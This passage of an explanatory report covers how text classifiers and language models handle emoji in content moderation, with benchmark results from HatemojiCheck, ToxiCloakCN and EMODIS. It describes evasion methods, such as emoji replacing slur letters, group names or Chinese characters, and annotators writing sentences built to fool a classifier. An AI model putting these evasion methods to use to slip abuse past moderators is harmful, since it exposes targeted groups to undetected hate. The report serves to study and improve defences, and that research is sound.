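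A text classifier receives U+1F52B in all of these cases, but the drawing may change who uses the emoji and why, so an association that a model learned from one year's posts may not hold in another. The toy design didn't remove the emoji's negative associations. Zhukova and Herring cite 2021 work by Wiegand and Ruppenhofer that included the water gun among the negative emoji that helped a model tell whether a swear word was abusive.

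Unlike the classifier, a human reviewer sees one specific picture, on a work computer, and may not realise that the sender saw a toy or that the recipient saw a gun. A review tool could display both versions if the platform had recorded which device and software each person used. Hillberg and colleagues built software that shows how a message would look on many devices, and released it so that others could make preview tools.

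### Custom and generated emoji

Custom emoji and stickers mostly avoid differences in rendering, because Android and iPhone users see much the same picture. But they have no code point, so moderators lose the easiest way to collect evidence about a symbol.

Emojipedia could collect tweets containing the peach because every peach has the same Unicode number. If ten Discord servers upload the same racist cartoon as a custom emoji, it can have ten IDs and ten names. A platform can fingerprint an uploaded file to look for copies, but even a small edit changes an exact fingerprint. More tolerant matching finds lightly edited copies but sometimes confuses two pictures that only look alike. Neither method shows what the picture means on a particular server.

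A community's own emoji have no official names to look up, and a public dictionary is unlikely to include a symbol that 40 people use. Communities also use emoji and similar images to cause harm. Zhukova and Herring cite research by Kim, Wohn and Cha (2022) on the live-streaming site Twitch, which has its own small pictures called emotes. Users replaced letters in racist and other abusive words with emotes to get past automated moderation, and a model detected toxic messages better once it could identify those substitutions. Zhukova and Herring also cite Matamoros Fernández (2018), who reported that a far-right party in Belgium used Facebook's reaction emoji and stickers to amplify Islamophobia.

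Generated emoji can be even harder to interpret. A person can make a Genmoji for a single message, so a moderator may have no earlier use to compare it with. Its written description covers what the picture shows but not what the sender means by it. If an app displays only the description, one person may see a suggestive drawing and another a few bland words, which is similar to the renderer problem.

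### Whose reading becomes the label

Developers usually label posts for a safety classifier by asking several annotators and keeping the majority's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of younger readers and 70% of older readers would call a certain message with a fire emoji a threat. If 60% of the annotators are young, 40% of all the answers will be "threat", and the message will be labeled harmless. If only 30% are young, 55% of the answers will be "threat", and the same message will be labeled a threat. A classifier that calls the message harmless would be right by the first set of labels and wrong by the second, even though both groups read the message the same way as before.

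The single label also doesn't show how close the vote was. A classifier can score 100% against the first set of labels and still contradict two in five readers on this message, and a developer who sees only the score won't know that those readers disagreed.

When each label comes from one person, disagreement between people limits how well a classifier can score. The 25% disagreement in the 2016 study by Miller and colleagues gives a rough idea of the limit. If people split evenly between two answers on half the drawings and were unanimous on the rest, two random people would disagree 25% of the time, and the best possible model would match one random person's answer 75% of the time on average. If every drawing instead split people about 85 to 15, they would disagree almost as often, but the best possible model would match about 85% of the time. People in that study rated the mood of isolated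 faces, so the limit for judging whether posts break a rule could be higher or lower.

Using the majority answer of many annotators makes the labels more stable and raises the score a model can reach, but readers still disagree. Developers can instead keep the full distribution of answers and train the model to predict, for example, that 40% of readers would see a threat. They can also record which groups the annotators belong to, so a service for teenagers might give more weight to teenagers' readings of a thumbs up. Annotators should see the emoji as the sender or the recipient saw it, since a label for the pistol emoji (U+1F52B) may depend on whether the annotator's screen showed a toy.

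Keeping the split in labels doesn't help much when most annotators don't know a code. For example, ten annotators might label this post from an anti-vaccine group: "Had my second slice 🍰 and spent the day in bed." Two know that a slice is a dose of vaccine, and eight think the writer ate too much cake. The eight are wrong about what the writer meant, so a majority vote would discard the right answer. But an older reader who feels threatened by the fire emoji is reporting a real reaction, even if the sender meant no harm. Annotators therefore need separate questions about what the sender probably meant and how a recipient would take it, and the first should go to people who know the community.

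## How text classifiers process emoji and where tests show they fail

A text classifier can learn only from the input it receives, however carefully developers label their examples. It receives an emoji as a short sequence of numbers, and how software prepares those numbers affects which mistakes the classifier makes. Researchers have measured these mistakes in some detail for hate speech, but hardly at all for sexual messages.

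### From the peach to a score

The peach in "She just sent me a 🍑 last night" reaches the platform as code point U+1F351, usually in a format called UTF-8. UTF-8 writes each character as one to four bytes of eight binary digits each. An English letter needs one byte and the peach needs four. UTF-8 spreads the code point's binary digits over those four bytes. Each byte begins with a few fixed digits that show whether it starts a character or continues one.

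| | First byte | Second byte | Third byte | Fourth byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed digits | 11110 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Digits from the code point | 000 | 011111 | 001101 | 010001 |
| Whole byte in base 16 | F0 | 9F | 8D | 91 |

The eggplant emoji becomes the bytes F0 9F 8D 86, which differ from the peach's only in the last byte. The pizza slice and the maple leaf also start with F0 9F 8D, because Unicode gave many plants and foods neighbouring numbers.

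Software called a tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens. Many language models use a method called byte-pair encoding to decide where to cut. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), an account of building a language model for Luganda, a language of Uganda, describes the procedure:

1. Start with a vocabulary of the 256 possible byte values.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the training text.
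3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token and add it to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary is as large as the developers want, in this case 8,192 tokens.

Common words become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. If the training text contains plenty of emoji, the bytes F0 and 9F will soon merge, since most emoji start with them, and 8D may follow. The final byte, 91, will merge with them only if the peach appears often enough in that text. Otherwise the model receives the peach as two tokens, one that also begins the eggplant emoji and one that also ends the sheep and crown emoji.

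*When Smiley Turns Hostile* (2025) reports a test of 1,393 single-character emoji on the tokenisers of several language models. The tokenisers of GPT-4o and a Llama 3 model split more than 97% of the emoji into two or more tokens.

The model uses each token's ID number to look up a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The model's layers then adjust each vector according to the others in the message, so the peach emoji's vector after "salted caramel" will differ from its vector after "sent me a". A final step turns the result into a score.

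The drawing plays no part in any of this. The model would receive the same four bytes if every phone drew a bicycle.

### Three ways to handle an emoji

Older models often have a fixed vocabulary and replace anything outside it with a single "unknown" token. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues note in *HATEMOJI* (2021) that BERT, a Google model that many hate speech classifiers build on, does this to emoji by default. The peach, eggplant, knife and heart emoji all become the same token, which shows that something was there but not what it was. If two messages are identical except that one has a knife where the other has a heart, and only the first is a threat, the model must give both the same score and will get one of them wrong.

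*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a tokeniser that starts from raw bytes never needs an unknown token, because it can represent any character as bytes. But it doesn't link an emoji to the word for the same thing. *When Smiley Turns Hostile* found very little overlap between the tokens for an emoji and the tokens for the matching word. A model may have learned from thousands of posts how people insult women, but it has to learn separately that a picture of a woman can replace the word. Training text probably contains enough examples to learn this for popular emoji, but too few for rare ones.

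The third method replaces each emoji with its official name. BERTweet, a model trained on 850 million English tweets, turns the crying face into ":crying_face:" before processing it, so the model can apply what it has learned about crying. The peach emoji's name, however, refers to the fruit. Maier observed that people use the eggplant emoji to mean a penis much more often than they use the word "eggplant" that way, so treating the emoji and the word as the same discards evidence. BERTweet's colons keep them distinct, and with enough tweets a model can learn that ":peach:" and "peach" appear in different contexts, but software that removes the colons loses this distinction.

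An emoji's name can also hide who a message is about. Kirk and colleagues found that Twitter users commonly referred to Muslims with the emoji that Unicode calls a person wearing a turban.

There is some evidence on which method works best, but none of it isolates the effect of the method. Kirk and colleagues trained two models of almost the same size on the same hate speech data: BERTweet, which converts emoji to names, and DeBERTa, which uses byte-pair encoding. DeBERTa did better every time, so converting emoji to names didn't seem to help much, but the models also differ in other ways.

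They also tested two BERT models, which were right on only 58% and 55% of the cases in a test of hateful emoji. The unknown token probably contributed, but it can't fully explain the result, because the same models scored only 63% and 60% on a similar test of plain text. Both models also had few hateful tweets with emoji to learn from, only about 100 in one's training data and about 700 in the other's, going by the researchers' percentages.

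### HatemojiCheck

HatemojiCheck, which Kirk and colleagues built in 2021, is a functional test of hateful emoji, meaning a set of short, clear cases that each check one ability of a classifier. To learn how people use emoji in hateful posts, the researchers searched Twitter for suspicious combinations of emoji and words and sorted a sample of 3,295 tweets by what the emoji contributed. They settled on seven functions, such as replacing a threatening verb, replacing the name of the group under attack or reversing the tone of a neutral sentence.

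The researchers wrote sentence templates for each function and filled them in with six groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people and Muslims. This gave 2,126 hateful sentences. They then made small edits to produce 1,804 matched contrasts. Some replace the target with something that hate speech rules don't protect, such as accountants or pizza. Others make the hostile part friendly or replace the emoji with words. Three annotators labelled all 3,930 cases, and the researchers replaced 119 that were ambiguous or unrealistic.

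The contrasts are meant to expose classifiers that get the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, "My new manager is a woman" is neutral, but adding a disgust emoji makes it hateful. A classifier that flagged every sentence containing "woman" would correctly flag the version with the emoji but would also flag the neutral one.

Kirk and colleagues ran the test on Google's Perspective API, using its score for attacks on identity and a threshold of 0.5. It was right on 69% of cases. This is only slightly better than flagging every case, which would have been right on 68% because 2,654 of the 3,930 cases are hateful.

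The breakdown by function is more useful. The last column of the table below is for a model the researchers later retrained on emoji.

| Type of sentence | Correct label | Perspective correct | Retrained model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji replaces a threatening verb | Hateful | 94% | 84% |
| Friendly emoji in the same place | Acceptable | 20% | 73% |
| Emoji replaces the name of the group | Hateful | 14% | 83% |
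| Emoji replaces an insulting description | Hateful | 92% | 100% |
| Friendly emoji in the same place | Acceptable | 25% | 93% |
| Emoji replace two of these at once | Hateful | 0% | 77% |
| Negative emoji after a neutral sentence | Hateful | 73% | 87% |
| Positive emoji after a hateful sentence | Hateful | 93% | 89% |
| Emoji replace letters or parts of words | Hateful | 59% | 91% |

Perspective caught 14% of the hateful sentences when an emoji replaced the group's name and 98% when the researchers wrote the name out. It caught none of the 288 sentences in which emoji replaced two key parts.

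Perspective was right on 94% of the sentences in which an emoji stood for a threatening verb, but on only 20% of those in which a friendly emoji replaced the verb. It wrongly flagged the other 80% as hateful. It classified the sentences much the same way whether the emoji was a weapon or a heart, because the group's name was still written in words.

When the researchers removed the emoji from sentences like the one about the new manager, nothing hateful remained, yet Perspective correctly classified only 35% of them as not hateful. Much of its 73% accuracy on the versions with a negative emoji therefore comes from sentences it would have flagged without the emoji.

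Perspective relied heavily on words that name groups, so it missed abuse that didn't use them and flagged friendly messages that did. These false flags affect the people the system is supposed to protect, who presumably mention their own groups more than most people do.

This wasn't limited to one service or to 2021. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five missed hate in coded language, and they wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate or reclaimed a slur. The study wasn't about emoji, but a classifier with these weaknesses would probably make the same mistakes on HatemojiCheck.

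### Retraining on emoji

Kirk and colleagues then tried to correct the weaknesses. They started with a DeBERTa model already trained on about 469,000 labelled texts and four rounds of trickier ones, almost all without emoji. Ten trained annotators spent a week writing sentences with emoji, some hateful and some not, that they hoped the model would misclassify. Two other annotators checked each label. The original writer then changed either the emoji or a few words so that the label flipped, and both versions went into the dataset. The researchers retrained the model on the new sentences, and the annotators tried to fool it again the following week.

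Three rounds of annotators trying to fool the model produced HatemojiBuild, a dataset of 5,912 sentences. In the first week, more than 60% of their attempts succeeded. That rate fell by 24 percentage points in the second week and by one more point in the third.

The researchers mostly reported results as F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

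The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of precision and recall. The invented peach classifier in the first section, with 50% precision and 80% recall, would have an F1 of 0.62.

| Model | F1 on new emoji sentences | F1 on plain text | Accuracy on HatemojiCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on emoji | 0.49 | 0.85 | 78% |
| After one round | 0.77 | 0.84 | 88% |
| After two rounds | 0.76 | 0.84 | 87% |
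| After three rounds | 0.76 | 0.84 | 87% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first round of about 2,000 sentences, of which the researchers used about 1,600 for training. They repeated each training sentence 100 times so that the much larger stock of older text wouldn't outweigh the new material. The model's performance on plain text barely dropped. Later rounds made too little difference to rank reliably, since the new emoji test had only 593 sentences and the researchers trained each version once.

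The annotators' tactics may explain why the gains stopped. In the first round they often replaced the name of a group with an emoji, a regular pattern that a model can learn from a modest number of examples. By the third round this no longer worked, so they turned to irony and mockery. The model still misclassified about a quarter of the new emoji sentences.

Kirk concluded from these results that detecting emoji-based hate "is not a fundamentally difficult task" and that companies had little excuse for failing at it. That is fair for simple replacements, but the training mainly helped the model catch more hate. Its recall on HatemojiCheck rose from 77% to 90%, while the share of acceptable sentences it classified correctly rose only from 80% to 82%. After the first round, it still flagged as hateful more than half of the neutral sentences that mentioned a group.

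The jump in F1 from 0.49 to 0.77 may also slightly overstate the model's improvement, because the same ten people wrote both the training and test sentences, and the model could have learned some of their habits. The gain on HatemojiCheck, which other people wrote and labelled, was smaller but still substantial.

HatemojiCheck is deliberately easy. Its short English sentences, made up for the test, use 36 emoji and cover open hatred of six groups. Kirk and colleagues describe it as a minimum standard, so a high score shows only that a classifier doesn't have the weaknesses the test checks for.

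The test also contains no sexual innuendo. The researchers removed every case that the annotators found ambiguous, which makes the results easy to score but excludes the ambiguity that makes a peach emoji hard to classify. A classifier could get all 3,930 cases right and still be unable to tell whether a peach emoji means fruit or something sexual.

### What became of Perspective

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, was already working on a replacement model that does not use an ordinary tokeniser. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which takes in raw bytes, considers blocks of one to four bytes at each position, and learns how much weight to give each block size. A four-byte block is just long enough to hold a peach emoji.

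After further training on the HatemojiBuild data, the larger of two model versions classified 90.8% of HatemojiCheck correctly, compared with 87.9% for the best model from Kirk and colleagues. Lees and colleagues suspect that the learned blocks had adapted to emoji. That is possible, but the three-point gap isn't strong evidence for it because the models also differ in size and earlier training.

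The 90.8% also shouldn't be read as a score for the public service. When Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021, only ten newly added languages used it, and English stayed on the existing system for the time being. The launch also isn't evidence that any version had the extra emoji training.

Jigsaw kept changing the English service, so nobody can say how it would have done in later years without testing it again. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and report that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes. In one case they cite, researchers rescored the same prompts with a later version, and the number it labelled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scored each text without the surrounding conversation and read only the first 501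 characters, so an emoji after that point would not have affected the score.

The 2021 test will soon be impossible to repeat, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw said it would handle access requests only until February 2026, so by December only existing users could still run HatemojiCheck on the service.

Their replacement options include newer classifiers and general language models, but no one seems to have published HatemojiCheck results for the moderation products on sale in 2025 and 2026. The nearest recent evidence is about hate speech in general. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compared Perspective, open-source classifiers and GPT-5.1 on tweets in several languages. In every language, using the software alone would have either removed large amounts of acceptable content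 or left up a substantial share of the hate speech. Many of the classifiers' most confident mistakes were tweets that swore or sounded aggressive without attacking a protected group. Classifiers that have this much trouble with ordinary words probably have trouble with emoji too.

### Emoji in Chinese text

Newer tests of emoji replacement are mostly in Chinese. Many Chinese users evade keyword censorship by replacing characters with emoji that have similar meanings or similar-sounding names.

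*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, before and after a program replaced about 30% of the characters in each with emoji. The models were COLDetector, a BERT-based classifier for offensive Chinese; three open language models that the researchers had trained further on a separate set of labelled Chinese sentences; and GPT-4o. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for offensive sentences and the F1 for acceptable ones. Random guessing would give about 0.50.

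| Model | Original sentences | With emoji |
|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.75 |

For these results, the language models received their instructions in Chinese. All five scores fell slightly. COLDetector's barely changed, but it was not far above guessing to begin with. With English instructions, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.76 to 0.62, more than three times its drop with Chinese instructions.

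Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain some of its answers and found that it had sometimes called a sentence offensive for a reason unrelated to what the writer meant. Such answers still count as correct in the score.

Each altered sentence kept the label of its original, so some of the drop may come from sentences that a human reader would also struggle with. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in a similar dataset. Four annotators helped check it by rating sentences from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (perfectly clear), and the researchers removed any that scored below 3. The emoji versions averaged 3.9. All nine language models they tested with Chinese instructions still caught less of the toxic text once it contained emoji, with losses ranging from less than one percentage point to about 24.

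A classifier can do much better when its developers train it on the same kind of replacement. In *MMBERT*, Xue, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained several models on part of the ToxiCloakCN data and tested them on the rest. A Chinese version of BERT was right 81% of the time, and their own model, MMBERT, 94%.

Unlike most text classifiers, MMBERT receives pictures of the written words and a synthetic recording of them along with the text, so it has access to how an emoji is drawn. Adding only the pictures gave 88% accuracy, and adding only the speech gave 91%. Speech may have helped more because so many replacements depend on sound. The model relied most on the pictures when the sentences contained emoji or other foreign elements, which suggests that an emoji's appearance is useful information.

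MMBERT would probably perform worse on a live platform than in these tests. The figures combine emoji with replacements by similar-sounding characters. The same program altered the training and test sentences, so a model could partly learn that program's dictionary, whereas real users keep inventing new replacements. Xue and colleagues report choosing the best model settings on the test set, which tends to inflate scores. The published F1 for plain BERT is higher than both its precision and its recall, which is arithmetically impossible, so the accuracy figures are safer to use.

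### When a few examples are too few

Training a model on a few examples can help it catch more toxic sentences with emoji, but it can also make the model wrongly flag many more acceptable ones. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Before extra training, it caught 73% of the toxic sentences with emoji and wrongly flagged 2.7% of acceptable ones. After training on 10 examples, it caught 95% but wrongly flagged 31% of acceptable sentences. Training on 20 or 40 examples gave similar results.

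To see what this would mean in practice, imagine 1,000 posts of which 50 are toxic and use emoji in this way.

| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Toxic posts caught | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37 | 26 | 59% |
| Ten examples in the instructions | 44 | 38 | 54% |
| Trained on ten examples | 48 | 291 | 14% |

The training would catch 11 more toxic posts but produce 265 more false positives. The middle row shows another method that Yang and colleagues tested, which leaves the model unchanged and puts ten labelled and explained examples into its instructions each time. This method achieved most of the increase in detection and added far fewer false positives.

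The trained model hadn't really learned the replacements either. Native speakers who checked its explanations found that it had misinterpreted 43% of the emoji cases. It wrongly flagged a post admiring someone who runs five kilometres every day because it treated the emoji as offensive. It had apparently learned to treat odd-looking text as a bad sign, which is close to a blanket rule against emoji.

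HatemojiBuild avoided the worst of this by pairing nearly every hateful sentence with an almost identical acceptable one. The model couldn't predict the label from the presence of an emoji, so it had to use the rest of the sentence. Each round also added about 2,000 sentences instead of ten. A platform that trains only on the violations it missed has neither the acceptable counterparts nor as many examples.

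### Sexual emoji

No published benchmark seems to measure how often dedicated text classifiers correctly interpret the peach or eggplant emoji. A HatemojiCheck-style test of this would need pairs of messages that contain the same emoji, one sexual and one not, labeled by people who could read the whole conversation. Huang and colleagues built a similar test for language models, but their test doesn't cover moderation classifiers or whether a message breaks a rule.

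The closest study, *The Hidden Language of Harm* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), examined 9,285 tweets from 2019 that GPT-4 had labelled offensive. The researchers grouped the tweets by subject. The droplets, the eggplant and the tongue were among the most frequent emoji in the sexual group, along with faces that people mostly use in a friendly way, such as the heart eyes.

They also took 1,000 random tweets containing each emoji on their list and had GPT-4o judge how many were offensive, which gives an approximate base rate for each emoji. Most of the emoji in the highest category were objects used to dehumanise someone or to suggest a body part. But that category starts at 30% offensive tweets, so a filter that removed every tweet with such an emoji could be wrong more than half the time.

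These percentages are a rough guide at best. Zhou and colleagues counted any profanity as offensive, so a cheerful tweet with a swear word would qualify, while a sexual hint that nobody minded might not. The labels also came from a language model, GPT-4o, so any coded message it mistook for a harmless one would count as harmless in the study.

To find the 9,285 offensive tweets, the researchers first ran a text classifier and kept only tweets that scored above 0.5. A tweet whose only sexual content was a peach emoji would probably have scored too low to be included.

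## Whether language models can use context to choose the right meaning

A language model moderating a message such as the one about the peach can also be given the earlier conversation, the platform's rules and notes on what particular symbols currently mean. In tests so far, language models have used this extra information fairly well for familiar double meanings but much less well for codes used by one small community.

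### Rules the model can read

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a trained text classifier has to infer the policy from labeled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead receive the policy directly and output their reasoning along with the decision.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical input, which contains an instruction, the policy, the post and the account name. The model returns a label, a probability and an explanation, and the operator applies a threshold to the probability, as with any other classifier. An operator can also add a glossary note that takes effect with the next message, such as "Members often use the peach to mean buttocks, but in the gardening channel it means fruit."

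A general-purpose model may not follow the supplied policy if it learned a different idea of harm. *CoPE* (2025) addressed this by training a small moderation model on policies that contradict each other. One hate speech policy might ban subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. The same post then has different correct labels, so the model can only get both right by using the policy it receives.

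*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that accepts a custom policy and can either return a quick verdict or write out its reasoning first. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that stores past decisions in a library and labels a new post according to the most similar ones, so operators change the policy by editing the library.

OpenAI acknowledges that its reasoning models can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that running them on every post is slow and expensive. For some subjects, it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that its reasoning model examines. This could be a problem for emoji, because if the first classifier gives a low score to a message that uses a peach emoji suggestively, the message never reaches the reasoning model, which could have interpreted it correctly.

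### What EMODIS measured

EMODIS, the test that the peach sentence comes from, is the most direct measure of whether language models can use context to interpret emoji. For each of its 1,000 sentences, Huang and colleagues wrote a question about the emoji and two short contexts that call for different answers. In one item, a woman posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. In the first context the news was shocking, and in the second people were discussing military action. The model receives one context at a time and answers in a word or short phrase, without a list of options.

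Huang and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. For each sentence, let *a* be 1 if the model is right in the first context and 0 if it is wrong, and let *b* be the same for the second context. With N sentences, the scores are:

Query-wise accuracy = the sum of (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2N

Pair-wise accuracy = the sum of (*a* × *b*) ÷ N

Query-wise accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. Pair-wise accuracy is the share of sentences for which it answers correctly in both contexts.

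Suppose a test has ten sentences containing the peach emoji, each paired with one context about fruit and one about flirting. A model that always chooses the sexual meaning would answer 10 of the 20 questions correctly, for a query-wise accuracy of 50%. Its pair-wise accuracy would be 0%, because it would never get both contexts right for the same sentence. A keyword filter that lists the peach emoji behaves the same way, because the context never changes its output.

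| | Query-wise | Pair-wise | Pair-wise, social intent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4 | 75.2% | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Ernie Bot 4.0 | 71.8% | 52.5% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 68.2% | 48.0% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.5% | 36.7% | 27.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | 38.2% | 13.5% | 11.9% |

GPT-4's two scores imply that it was right in both contexts for 58.8% of sentences, in exactly one for 32.8% and in neither for 8.4%. People were rarely right in only one.

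The last column covers items that depend on the sender's tone or attitude, such as whether a gesture shows sincere acceptance or a brush-off. Gemini 2.5 did especially badly on these, scoring 28.5%, but that score doesn't measure how well it reads sexual hints. Huang and colleagues use a different category, "temporal information", for an example that contrasts a chat about snacks with an intimate exchange. Gemini scored 63.1% in that category.

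### A preference for the familiar meaning

Some of the errors came from models choosing an emoji's most common meaning regardless of context. Huang and colleagues measured this on items with the red lantern, performing arts and hourglass emoji, in which the literal and figurative meanings were each correct 41 times. GPT-4 chose the literal meaning 35 times and the figurative one 47 times, a difference small enough to be chance. LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model, chose the literal meaning 11 times and the figurative one 71 times. Ernie Bot instead chose the lantern's literal meaning slightly too often.

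Huang and colleagues also report that models consistently interpreted the peach and snake emoji figuratively, even when the context favoured the fruit or the animal, but they don't give counts for either emoji. A moderation model that did the same would wrongly flag fruit sellers even if it received the whole conversation.

### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4 was one of the models tested and also graded all the answers, which could have biased the results in its favour. Human graders checked a sample of its grades and agreed with 98.5% of those it gave its own answers. They also gave it a slightly higher pair-wise score than it had given itself, so self-grading doesn't seem to have inflated its results.

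Another published measure, how often each model gave different answers in the two contexts, looks unreliable. Huang and colleagues report 40.6% for GPT-4, but the figure should be at least 58.8%, because a model can't get both contexts right without giving different answers. The accuracy scores don't depend on this measure.

The test cases could be easier than real messages because the researchers wrote every context to settle the meaning, while real conversations often leave it open. But the contexts are also very short, which could make the test cases harder, since two people who have been flirting for an hour leave many more clues.

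GPT-4 dates from 2023, and companies have since replaced all the models in the table with better ones. No one seems to have published EMODIS scores for the leading models of late 2026, so 58.8% is one older model's score, not a limit on what language models can do.

### Newer models and coded posts

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on real posts. Two annotators labelled 2,000 TikTok captions and Bluesky posts for coded language (words or symbols that hide a sensitive meaning) and found it in 44.8% of them. The researchers then had three models make the same decision, with and without a guide in the instructions. The guide describes 11 ways of hiding a meaning, such as replacing a word with a similar-sounding one or a picture.

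| Model | Accuracy without guide | Accuracy with guide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% |

Of the 72 posts in which emoji or other symbols carried some of the coded meaning, GPT-5.4 flagged 60 without the guide and 67 with it. It did worse on 128 posts that gave an existing expression a new meaning, flagging 72 without the guide and 91 with it. A plausible reason is that emoji used in place of a word look unusual, while a sentence that uses "cake" to mean vaccines can look ordinary.

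These figures measure only recall. Firoozfar and colleagues don't report how often the models wrongly flagged innocent posts with emoji, which a platform would need to know before using one of these models. When they had GPT-5.4 mark the exact coded words, the guide raised its recall from 48% to 62% but lowered its precision from 79% to 71%. The researchers had searched for posts likely to contain codes. Coded posts would be much rarer in an ordinary feed, so precision there would probably be lower still.

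The models varied more on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews, about half of which contained coded language. Without the guide, GPT-5.4 was right on 58% of the reviews and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 72%. Always answering "no code" would have been right on 51%. The guide raised GPT-5.4's score to 70% and Claude's to 81%, even though it hadn't been adapted to Chinese.

### Applying a written policy

A moderator must also decide whether a post breaks a particular platform's rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several vision-language models the written policy of the social media platform Bluesky and tested them on real posts with text and images. Human reviewers judged that 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 posts broke the rules.

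| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Bluesky's moderation had no false positives in this sample but missed most of the violations. The models caught far more, with some false positives. The sample had only about 27 violations, so each one changes recall by almost four percentage points, and small differences between the models mean little. The test also covers violations of every kind, so a model that does well on it by catching explicit pictures may still miss coded emoji.

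The models flagged far too much when the policy gave only short descriptions of each type of harm. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. An operator who doesn't want to flag recipes should probably write that exception into the policy instead of relying on the model to infer it. Examples of past decisions can also be used instead of detailed rules. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59 with this approach, though it cost 2.7 times as much.

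Models built specifically for safety did worse in this test than general ones. *Shieldstral* (2026) was trained to distinguish between similar categories of harm so that it could adapt to its users' policies. With Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct.

### What a definition can change

Adding a definition doesn't always help a model distinguish two meanings. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) examined this with reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves with pride or affection. Like the peach emoji, a reclaimed slur looks the same whichever way the writer means it. They tested eight models, most from 2024, on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had labelled.

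Without definitions, the models rarely agreed with the community labels much more often than chance would predict. Definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" improved the performance of GPT-4o and some others but worsened that of Llama 3.1 and one more model. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, improved the most after the researchers added a sentence to its policy allowing reclaimed use. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the harm scores it gave fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hostile ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had become more lenient but no better at telling the two apart, although the larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that it may have improved slightly. A glossary note explaining that most peach emoji on a service refer to fruit could also make a classifier more lenient and let more sexual messages through.

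The models' explanations changed more than their decisions. The models used terms from the definitions whichever label they chose, and "reclamatory", a word from the instructions, became one of the most typical words in explanations of why a post was derogatory. An explanation can still help a human reviewer notice that a model has taken a coded message literally. But a fluent explanation that mentions the right rule isn't good evidence that the model applied it correctly.

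### Threads and local knowledge

Moderators often don't have the conversation that would show what a symbol means. According to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), most systems that detect hate speech or toxicity classify each comment without the one it replies to or the rest of the thread. Majumdar and colleagues also tested their models this way, and note that whether a reply is rude may depend on the thread.

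Giving a model the surrounding thread doesn't always improve its results. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which article titles or previous comments raised F1 by two to six points, and others in which extra context made no difference or made results worse. In a busy chat, the previous 20 messages may belong to three unrelated conversations.

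*Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) tested how context affects the interpretation of 100 difficult messages from Discord servers linked to cybercrime and other harmful activity. Three graduate students in Japan explained what each message meant by itself, then with the 20 messages before and after it, and finally with the channel's full history, web searches and help from a language model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, did the same task with only the first two amounts of context. Other graders compared each explanation with a reference answer.

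| Information available | People correct (average) | GPT-OSS-120B correct |
|---|---|---|
| The message only | 2.7 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| 20 messages before and after | 5.3 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Full history and outside sources | 62.7 of 100 | Not tested |

Given the same information, the model did much better than the students, probably because it had learned a lot of English slang in training. The students' final score may be somewhat too high, because they had agreed on the reference answers among themselves before an expert reviewed them. Still, the large increase in their score suggests that nearby messages often don't explain a code and that someone has to look further.

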